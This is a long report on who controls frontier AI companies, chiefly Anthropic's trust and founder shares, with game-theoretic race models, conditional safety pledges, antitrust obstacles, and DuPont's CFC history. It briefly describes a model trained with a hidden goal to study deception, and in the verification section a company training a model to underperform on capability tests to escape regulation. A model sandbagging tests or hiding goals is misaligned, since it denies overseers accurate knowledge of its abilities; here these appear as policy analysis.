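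| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, who are not allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic. The trust's lawyers explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that its power to elect directors was to grow in stages. The current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members could therefore be good at spotting conflicts of interest but depend on the company's own researchers to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

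Press accounts differ on who chooses the seventh director. The prospectus cover mentions only two groups of directors, and no seat that the trust and the founders fill jointly. The trust elects the Class T directors, who form a majority, and shareholders elect the rest in a vote where the founders' single share carries 50.1% of the votes. On a board of seven, the trust would therefore choose at least four directors, and the founders could decide the others.

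NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can only change the Class T directors. It can't order a slowdown or dismiss Amodei. To stop a training run against Amodei's wishes, the trustees would have to persuade or replace those directors, and the new majority would then have to instruct or dismiss him. Each step would give founders, staff and investors time to organise.

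Anthropic's trustees may not own shares, a rule that keeps money out of their judgment, but it does not apply to the directors, who would vote on a delay. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, had only 9,410 shares before the offering, but a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million worth. Christopher Liddell, who sits on the board's safety and risk committee, proposed to buy $3 million worth, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

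### How the seven founders vote

Amodei cannot use the 50.1% alone. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to cast the Class F share's votes, so any four can usually decide it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not one of the seven.

According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, some decisions need more than a simple majority of the founders. If too few founders agree, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. Ordinary investors could therefore decide the result if one founder left and the other six split evenly.

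The Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each founder also has another 1.6% of the total vote through their own Class A shares. If all seven agree, they have about 61% of the votes on general matters. That is enough to pass or defeat a shareholder proposal for slower development, even if every other investor votes the other way. Neither result would decide the pace of development, because the board directs the business.

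This arrangement ends if fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days. A 450-day transition then begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. With three founders left, two could still decide most votes. Once the founders' share is gone, the trust will still choose most of the board, and Class A shareholders will elect the rest. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

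### Who can overrule the trust

Under the original design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said it allowed this because the trust was an experiment and might need correcting. It planned to raise the required majority as the trust gained power.

In 2024 *AI Lab Watch* published *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, which argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The company had not published the details. The same critic later obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and described its voting thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The critic found it slightly reassuring that the charter contained nothing worse than expected, but the original concerns remained. In June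 2026, Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust.

Anthropic's listing changed who can overrule its trust. Mowshowitz reads the new prospectus as allowing the founders to do so if the employees side with them. Outside shareholders cannot win a general vote against the founders, so the trust is now less vulnerable to investors and more vulnerable to the people whose work it is meant to check. In 2023, OpenAI's staff defeated their board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat and would also have a formal vote.

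According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions if the trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission. Under the ordinary law of public benefit corporations, those provisions would demand little of the directors.

Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in December 2023 that even creative governance structures would struggle to restrain the profit motive, because a company that needs a lot of money and rare talent has to satisfy the people who supply them. He also pointed out that independence from shareholders does not by itself make anyone serve the public. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and the public cannot vote them out.

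Anthropic answers the first objection by giving control to people who care about the mission. It describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". There is a good argument for letting somebody overrule the trust, because five trustees whom nobody could overrule could make a disastrous mistake, perhaps by stopping a company that was more careful than its competitors. But a founder who had come to care more about winning than about safety would also call the trustees mistaken, and outsiders have no way to tell these cases apart under this design. An independent court or regulator could hold the power to overrule the trust without having money at stake in the decision.

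Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, assured worried customers and investors in 2023 that OpenAI's crisis could not happen at Anthropic. Anthropic's structure does make it harder for the trustees to dismiss a chief executive suddenly, but it does little to stop staff and a large supplier of computing power from undoing a board's decision, as they did at OpenAI.

### What founders and employees own

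After the November listing, each founder held between 237 million and 242 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price and about $23 billion at the first day's close. Each had sold 3,378,378 shares, about 1.4% of their holding, for roughly $280 million. A delay that lowered the share price by a tenth would cost each founder about $2 billion.

It is hard to know how much this affects people who would still have $18 billion. Amodei has said all the co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they do, each dollar the shares lose costs them only 20 cents personally, though they may care just as much about the causes they fund. A founder can also give shares away and keep the votes. Amodei still votes 4.6 million shares that belong to charitable funds.

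Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns about 10% of Anthropic, and Amazon owns about 11%. The founders have a little over 9%, and buyers in the offering took about 5%. Other investors and the rest of the staff hold the remaining share, a little under two-thirds. Some employees have very large holdings. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, who joined in April 2024, had a combined 9.5 million shares and options, worth $788 million at the offer price before subtracting the cost of exercising the options.

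More junior staff can also have a lot at stake. In 2025 Anthropic let people who had worked there for at least two years sell up to a fifth of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Someone who sold a fifth of their shares for $2 million kept shares worth $8 million. Anthropic's valuation then rose from $61.5 billion to about $1.5 trillion, which would make those shares worth about $195 million, or somewhat less because the company has since issued new shares.

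Equity can discourage employees both from supporting a slowdown and from criticizing their managers. Suppose a researcher owns 200,000 shares and will receive another 50,000 if she stays for two more years. At $83 a share, a slowdown that cut the price by a tenth would cost her about $2.1 million. Losing her job would cost her the 50,000 shares she hasn't yet received, worth $4.15 million. She might vote for a slowdown in a secret ballot but not criticize her managers in public.

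Companies have sometimes deliberately used money to discourage dissent. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise.

A public listing weakens this kind of control. When Anthropic was private, the company decided when its employees could sell their shares, to whom and how many. Employees of a listed company can usually sell on the open market a few months after the offering. A researcher with $20 million in the bank can afford to resign in protest over a release, but she can also simply retire, and the company then loses a possible dissenter without any debate. Employees who stay have more reason to care about the share price, because they now see it every day.

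Google and Amazon hold mainly non-voting shares in Anthropic, but they can still influence it because it depends on them for sales and computing power. If Anthropic's trustees and founders disagreed about a slowdown, either company could strengthen one side by offering or refusing better terms. Even if a delay at Anthropic lowered the value of their shares, it might help their own competing models.

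### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) observes that Anthropic's structure has precedents. He also compares Anthropic with the New York Times Company, where the Ochs-Sulzberger family's special shares elect about 70% of the directors and public shareholders elect the rest. The family has kept control for generations, but unlike Anthropic's trustees, it also owns part of the business and shares in its profits.

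Control at Meta is much simpler. Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive, and his majority of the votes lets him replace any director who opposes him. The board could legally dismiss him, but he could then elect a new board that would reappoint him. Meta's advertising income would let him order a long pause in AI development without asking investors for funds, but nobody inside the company could force him to do so. Meta is therefore the clearest case of a company that pursues its controller's goals, and his beliefs about AI should predict its policy better than any general theory of the firm.

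At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a little more than half the votes through shares with ten votes each. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed about a slowdown, other shareholders could decide between them. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, can delay a model as long as the board supports him.

The founders of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would limit Google's control over the laboratory's most powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind's researchers can still warn their managers or resign, but no outside trust or foundation appoints the people they answer to.

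xAI now belongs to SpaceX, where Musk is chief executive. Regulatory filings from before the merger gave him about 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of its votes, and though the merger and the June listing will have changed these figures, he remains in control. SpaceX also has rockets and satellite internet to sell, so pausing Grok would not end its business. Whether it paused would depend mostly on Musk, who has warned for years that AI could be dangerous and has nonetheless built one of the companies racing to develop it.

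Founder control makes a slowdown easier to order, because one or two people can accept a loss that ordinary shareholders would punish. It also makes the order easy to reverse. A founder can resume development within a month, and the only people who could object are employees and directors whom the founder can dismiss. Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements could in principle keep a safety policy in place after the chief executive turns against it, but only if the bodies that appoint their directors are willing to use their power and can keep most of the staff.

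### Who can order a slowdown, block it or remove the people in charge

| Company | Who can order a slowdown | Who can block or undo it | Who can remove those in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or the company's board; the foundation's safety committee can halt releases | The board can overrule the chief executive; staff and major investors have no formal veto but forced a reversal in 2023 | The board can dismiss the chief executive; the foundation can replace the board |
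| Anthropic | The chief executive or the board | The board can overrule the chief executive; the founders, with employees, can overrule the trust if it forces a change of board | The board can dismiss the chief executive; the trust can replace most directors, and the founders' votes decide the other seats |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg; the board only while he allows it | The board on paper, but Zuckerberg can replace the board |
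| Alphabet | Pichai or the board | The board; Page and Brin, if they agree, by electing new directors | The board can dismiss Pichai; Page and Brin together can replace the board |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | Musk; the board only while he allows it | The board on paper, but nobody against his wishes while he controls the votes |

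## Why a company that fears its product may still race

A board that can order a slowdown may still decide against one if it expects a competitor to carry on. A small example from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when fear of a disaster stops a company.

### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms are developing the same kind of AI, and the market for it is worth 100. Each firm can race or slow down. If they make the same choice, they share the market equally, but if only one races, it takes 90 and the other gets 10. The chance of a disaster is 20% if either firm races and 5% if both slow down. A disaster destroys the market and also costs each firm L in lawsuits, fines and other losses.

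When L is 100, a firm that races alone can expect 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 100 = 52. The same calculation gives the other results.

| | Second firm slows | Second firm races |
|---|---|---|
| First firm slows | 42.5 each | −12 for the first, 52 for the second |
| First firm races | 52 for the first, −12 for the second | 20 each |

Each firm does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 52 instead of 42.5 if the other slows down, and 20 instead of −12 if the other races. Both firms therefore race and get 20 each, although they could have had 42.5 each by slowing down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the leading AI companies.

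If the loss L is above about 163, neither firm gains by breaking away from a joint slowdown, because slowing down together is worth 47.5 − 0.05L to each firm and racing alone is worth 72 − 0.2L. But a firm that expects its competitor to race should still race, however large L is, because it gets 40 − 0.2L by racing and only 8 − 0.2L by slowing down. Above that threshold, each firm does best by matching the other, so the obstacle to a joint slowdown is now a lack of trust rather than the temptation to cheat.

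How much a firm needs to trust the other depends on L. If L is 200, a firm should slow down only if it is at least 85% sure that the other will. If L is 1,000, about 20% is enough.

### How much of the harm a firm bears

L is the damage that falls on the firm, which may be a tiny part of the total. Suppose a disaster would cause a total loss of 10,000. A firm that bears 1% loses 100 and is tempted to race even if its competitor slows down. A firm that bears 2% loses 200 and would keep to a joint slowdown if it trusted its competitor to do the same.

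Limited liability keeps this share low, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Insurance may not fill the gap. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, Anthropic's prospectus warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry. Victims would bear the losses that neither the company nor its insurers could cover. Legally requiring developers to hold more capital or insurance against such harm would raise L, and could turn a problem of temptation into one of trust.

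The people who run a company may also consider losses that don't appear in its accounts. According to Nolan, Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If he means it, he believes AI could kill him and his family, which would be worse than any fine, so he would want to slow down if he could trust others to do the same. But a competitor whose leaders think the danger is imaginary would race anyway, and the best response to a firm that is certain to race is to race too. One company that doesn't believe in the danger can therefore keep all the others racing.

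That conclusion assumes that one firm's restraint does nothing for safety while the other races. If the chance of disaster instead fell from 20% to 12% when only one firm raced, a firm that stood to lose more than about 453 would slow down whatever its competitor did. The idea that a company achieves nothing by pausing alone is a factual claim about the danger, and it may be wrong.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

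In the two-firm game, a company either races or slows down. Real developers choose how much care to take, and some are ahead of others. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman included both features in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), the best-known model of an AI race. It has four ingredients:

- Capability. Each team has a skill level *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum μ.

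- Safety. Each team chooses a level *s* between 0 (reckless) and 1 (perfectly safe). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The chance of a disaster is then 1 − *s*, using the winner's safety level.

- Enmity. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. When *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins. When *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

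- Information. Teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

When *n* teams race without knowing anyone's capability, including their own, each can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety slightly, but this makes its own victory more dangerous. The two effects balance at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*ne*), where μ is the importance of skill relative to cutting corners and *e* is the enmity between teams. If that number is above 1, teams choose perfect safety. With μ = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. A third team raises it to 67%. If enmity falls by half, two teams choose perfect safety. A higher μ also reduces the danger, because cutting corners then decides fewer races.

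When everyone's capability is public, the runner-up limits how careful the leader can be. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the runner-up gets a payoff of (1 − *e*)*s*, so the runner-up will cut its own safety to that level to win, but no further. The leader can stay ahead only if its lead in capability is at least *es*, which limits its safety to its lead divided by *e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

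With two teams and μ = 1, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is 67%, compared with 50% when neither team knows anything. The finding that information can make a race more dangerous surprised the model's creators. It doesn't necessarily count against opening AI companies to inspection, because the teams in the model can't make agreements, so they use the information only to work out how much safety they must give up to win. Evidence that a competitor has kept a promise could make a race safer.

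Adding a team can reduce the danger. If enmity between teams is just 0.1 and each team knows only its own capability, a third team lowers the risk from about 39% to 37.5%. The best of three teams is usually more capable than the best of two, and needs fewer shortcuts.

The model's main weakness is that it ends with a single winner. In practice, AI companies have released a series of systems and shared the market, and a safe product may itself attract customers. All the teams in the model also agree on how much danger a given shortcut creates, whereas real developers disagree about this. And the risk in the model depends only on the winner, although a company that comes second can still release something dangerous.

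A country might race to build superintelligence because it believes the winner would gain overwhelming power. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that this belief also implies that racing is extremely dangerous. Governments that accepted this would face a problem of trust, not a prisoner's dilemma. The argument applies less neatly to companies, which can lose a fortune by coming second even if no one gains overwhelming power.

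*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, treats the danger as something that builds up month by month. With purely illustrative numbers, it supposes that development at full speed would carry a 75% chance of AI taking over irreversibly, and that regulation could reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If the danger does depend on the pace, a leader can reduce it by taking longer at the most dangerous stage, a choice that *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out.

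### Bills, customers and staff

Neither game includes debts. Anthropic's computing commitments came to $900.9 billion by the time it listed, and about half fall due before the end of 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. The National Law Review points out that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments. The bills are mostly fixed but revenue rises and falls with use, so slower growth could lead Anthropic to default on some of its financing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

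One of Anthropic's contracts directly penalises it for disappointing revenue. The company can cover some of its lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion in convertible notes to the chip supplier Broadcom. If it misses certain revenue conditions, the interest rate on the notes rises from 9% to 13%, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. On the full amount, that would cost an extra $1.7 billion a year. Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares at 15% below the market price, at the other shareholders' expense.

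These obligations make a long pause expensive, but Anthropic could afford to pause for several months if its directors thought it necessary. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what its commitments require over the following year. It then raised more through the share offering.

Lost sales may matter more than the bills. More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The article also reports an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a company that withheld a finished model for six months would release it when customers could already download one as good. Prices would probably have fallen too.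 Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI made a much larger cut in July.

Customers can leave quickly. Two of them supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of the largest have no long contracts, according to *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish account of the prospectus in Dagens PS. Promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down unsettled some of their startup customers, Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*.

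Employees give a company reasons both to race and to slow down. A researcher who wants to work on the most capable models may leave a company that falls behind and take their knowledge to a competitor. Other employees would welcome a slowdown. More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to support an international system for slowing development. The signatories accepted that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios. A company would therefore probably lose few of these employees by joining a coordinated slowdown, but it might lose some of its most ambitious researchers by slowing down alone.

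### Models that help build their successors

The prize is fixed in the two-firm game, but a developer that uses its best model for research may gain more from an early lead. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. He also reports that the company claims it will lose to its competitors if it doesn't manage this.

If a lead grows in this way, a firm that races alone might take 99 of the 100 instead of 90. The loss needed to make a joint slowdown stable then rises from about 163 to about 211. So the technical change that makes AI development more dangerous also makes breaking an agreement more tempting.

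Anthropic openly warns in its IPO filing that flaws in one model could pass to the next and be hard to find, and that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In an amended filing, it added that it may soon reach its internal threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", although it had not found that any current model was past it. The company admitted that it had sometimes been slow to notice such acceleration before, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It does not currently expect that Claude could safely design its successors without meaningful human oversight.

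That admission weakens any plan to race now and stop at the last safe moment. A developer can't rely on stopping in time if it may not learn that development has sped up until after it has happened. A competitor has the same problem, and neither can be sure how far the other has progressed.

### Is a careful leader better than a careless one?

Anthropic's founders fear AI but believe that leading on safety requires building advanced models, according to Vox's 2023 article *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. A Vox reporter watched researchers there plan a version of Claude with a hidden goal, to test whether ordinary training would remove the deception. Such experiments need a capable model, but not obviously the most capable one in the world or one that the company sells.

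Amodei wrote in September that refusing to build AI would either deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, but that building it too quickly is "reckless" (quoted in EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). He also thinks companies can compete on safety and still succeed commercially. If customers demand what the safest company offers, its competitors will have to offer it too.

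Suppose a careful company would run a 10% risk of disaster if it won the race, and a careless one 30%. If each is equally likely to win, the average risk is 20%. The careful company has made the world safer by taking part if the careless one would have run the same 30% risk alone, but it has made things worse if the careless one would have gone more slowly without a competitor and run only a 15% risk. The argument for taking part therefore rests on a guess, which nobody can check, about how the careless company would have behaved without a competitor.

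*Racing to the Precipice* suggests that a leader can be careful only in proportion to its lead, so a company with a narrow lead may have to give up most of the caution that justified joining the race. Every company can also think of itself as the careful one. OpenAI's founders hoped to keep AI out of less responsible hands, and several of them later ran competing companies.

The strongest evidence that a company joined the AI race for the sake of safety would be that it used a lead to slow down and take more care. A company that is well ahead can't claim, as one that is behind can, that it must catch up before it can be careful.

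### Pledges that depend on competitors

Anthropic's safety policy shows how competition can change a company's commitments. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards its models would need as they became more capable. The company promised to stop scaling them up if its safety measures could not keep pace. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, on the grounds that it would then be adding little to the risk.

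Anthropic removed its promise to pause on 24 February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion from investors. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay, lists what replaced the promise: non-binding safety goals, regular reports on risk, outside review in some cases, and safeguards that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic saw no point in binding itself alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

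Anthropic's new policy calls for a pause only if the company is leading the field and the risk of catastrophe is material, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Memorandum objects that participants in every arms race have reasoned as Kaplan does. That is true, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. In the two-firm game, a firm that expects the other to race is right to race too, even when both would be better off stopping.

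In June, Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown in its report *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did too.

Other developers have made their safeguards depend on competitors in different ways:

- OpenAI. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm.

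- Google DeepMind. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one company used them. Google's adoption of them may depend on whether others follow.

- Meta. Its February 2025 framework asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a competitor's model already makes the attack possible, Meta's adds nothing unique, so the standard can loosen as other companies release more.

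OpenAI's clause is the easiest for outsiders to check because it requires a public announcement. Google's clause gives the company more discretion. Meta's has no explicit exception for competition, but it could have much the same effect, since each dangerous release by another company makes the next one easier to justify.

A promise to slow down if others do makes sense for a company that wants a joint slowdown but doesn't trust its competitors. A company that expects its competitors never to slow down can make the same promise without giving anything up. If every company waits for another to slow down first, they all keep racing, even if they are all sincere. Only an arrangement that starts on the same day for everyone and lets each company check the others prevents this.

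### What Anthropic told investors about delay

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of competitors with looser rules, according to Yeni Şafak. As an example, the company said it had delayed the initial training of a new model for more than a month to protect it better against theft, according to EconoTimes.

The prospectus also explains why a company's own caution might not protect it. A serious accident with any company's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt Anthropic too, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Similarly, in the two-firm game, a firm that slows down alone still loses L whenever its competitor causes a disaster. This shared loss gives Anthropic a financial reason to want its competitors to be careful,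 but not to slow down first.

Meanwhile, investors learned that revenue follows new models. Anthropic described a steady stream of overlapping releases as part of staying at the frontier, and released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's call for a slowdown. According to Dagens PS, the company said the call concerned future models that could fully automate AI research, not current ones. This explanation is consistent with the company's stated fear of models that build their successors. It also means that the slowdown would restrict products Anthropic does not yet sell.

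Risk warnings in a prospectus are unreliable evidence of what a company believes. Lawyers include them partly because a company is harder to sue over a danger it has disclosed, so they have little reason to keep the list short. But investors can also sue over a misleading prospectus, which gives Anthropic some reason not to invent a conflict between safety and growth. Mowshowitz thinks the company instead played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to look like a normal business.

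### Why competitors can't simply agree

Companies that want to slow down together face a legal obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to release fewer products, or to release them later, looks very much like a cartel, because customers get less and the companies avoid the cost of competing, whatever their stated motives.

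Courts have been sceptical of safety as a justification for limiting competition. An engineers' society barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, holding that competitors may not decide that competition itself is unsafe. Agreements to delay technology are also suspect. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled.

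An AI slowdown differs somewhat, because the companies would be holding back something dangerous rather than a remedy. A court might also be more lenient toward a narrow agreement on testing standards than toward a general promise to train less. But a company's lawyers can't guarantee that leniency, and its competitors' customers could sue for three times their losses.

Antitrust law lets each company slow down on its own and say publicly why. Companies may also jointly ask the government for a law that slows them all. They can ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a planned agreement, though its answer does not stop private lawsuits. *Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) considers antitrust limits and proposes that developers pause when any developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. They could do so voluntarily under public pressure, by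 agreement, through a shared auditor, or because the law requires it. Legislation largely removes the antitrust problem, since the companies would be following a law rather than an agreement among themselves.

Even a lawful agreement needs checks, because a competitor could stop releasing models but keep training them. AI Futures Project proposes checking what companies do with their chips. A government might require companies to use at least 70% of their chips to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with the same access as employees would inspect the records. Because safety research is often hard to distinguish from research that makes a model more capable, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of their safety work. A company that passed off capability research as safety work would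 then be funding research that its competitors could read.

It could still cheat in other ways:

a. It could generate training data before the limits begin and use it later.

b. It could hire an outside firm to produce data with its models, and count the work as serving a customer.

c. It could train a model to do badly on tests of its ability to do AI research, so that regulators would see no reason to tighten the limits.

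The project suggests retraining models on research tasks to see whether they had been hiding their ability, and banning the purchase of AI-generated data. An alternative is to let companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old. Auditors would then have to decide which of a model's millions of tasks count as research.

Imperfect verification can still help, and quick detection can do more than a large penalty. In the two-firm game, a firm that cheats takes 90 because its competitor finds out too late. Suppose that inspectors usually catch the cheating early, and the other firm resumes development in time to keep 40 of the market. Racing alone then yields 48 − 0.2L instead of 72 − 0.2L, and the loss needed to make a joint slowdown stable falls from 163 to about 3. Even with L at 100, where racing was previously the better choice whatever the other firm did, a firm should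 now slow down if it thinks the other is at least 36% likely to do so.

Inspections don't cover developers outside the agreement. American companies and officials fear that slowing down would give China the lead, according to Axios. AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, because they copy and steal from American models and would have less to take. That would reduce the problem but not remove it, since a Chinese developer close behind would still catch up eventually and could then go ahead on its own.

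## What firms in other industries did when their products proved dangerous

Chemical companies had to compete with firms that weren't bound by the same rules long before AI companies did. In 1978 the United States banned aerosol sprays that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer, while most of Europe kept using them. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban. In 1986 the largest of them, DuPont, called for limits on CFCs in every country. Tobacco, oil and social media companies have also faced evidence that their products did harm, and comparing the four industries helps show when companies resist limits and when they ask for them.

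### DuPont and the ozone layer

CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled sprays and cleaned microchips. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorine from these gases was destroying the high-altitude ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont then had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1975 DuPont pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile it asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research, and warned that industries relying on CFCs employed 200,000 Americans.

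Johnson Wax, a DuPont customer that made household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large companies followed. This put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. CFC factories had too much capacity, and for more than a decade CFC prices rose no faster than inflation.

When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits on CFCs in 1980, DuPont helped organise an industry group to oppose them. The Reagan administration had little interest in new rules, and scientists soon lowered their estimates of ozone loss. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs (Dugoua, 2021, *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*), and customers had no reason to pay more while CFCs were legal.

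In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following June, two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every assumption they tried. One of them, Joe Steed, also believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits, but it wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, whereas the EPA wanted 10. DuPont then supported the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that committed countries to halving CFC production.

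On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, assured US senators that the company stood by its 1975 pledge, according to *Du Pont*, a critical history by Greenpeace. Eleven days later a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

### How far substitutes explain DuPont's change of position

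Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont pursued its commercial interests throughout. By 1986 the main CFCs earned little. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. But customers would buy the substitutes only if governments everywhere restricted CFCs. Refrigerator makers were unlikely to resist for long, because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

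DuPont said it decided to stop making CFCs because of the science. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week of the decision. That may be true, but the company had already turned to substitutes two years earlier, so the financial question was largely settled. The science also can't explain the whole change, because European producers had access to the same research and accepted limits more reluctantly. They still sold CFCs for sprays and faced less pressure at home. But the ozone hole did matter, because without it governments would have been much less likely to threaten to impose the rules that made substitutes profitable.

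Dugoua's patent counts cast doubt on a popular version of the commercial explanation, that the industry already had its substitutes ready. She counted American patents that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes and compared them with patents on other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. There were few patents on the substitutes before 1987, and the number was not growing. It then rose by 400% relative to the comparison group. A second statistical method gave a smaller rise of about 135%.

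Dugoua found that patenting increased gradually after the treaty was signed. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they would have rushed to patent them, and the increase would have been sudden. Chemists had known of the candidate molecules for decades, but companies still had to test whether they were toxic, learn to make them cheaply and redesign equipment to use them.

Her evidence weakens the claim that DuPont had a substitute ready, but it is compatible with Maxwell and Briscoe's account, which requires only that a company expect to develop a substitute before its competitors. DuPont proved too optimistic in some ways. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning instead of buying its new chemicals, and Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

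The 1987 treaty also dealt with the foreign competition that had hurt DuPont after 1978. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, and included the threat of a ban on imports of goods made with CFCs. Falkner (2005) considers the treaty only a partial solution and emphasises the later revisions. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, which was easier to accept once companies were developing alternatives.

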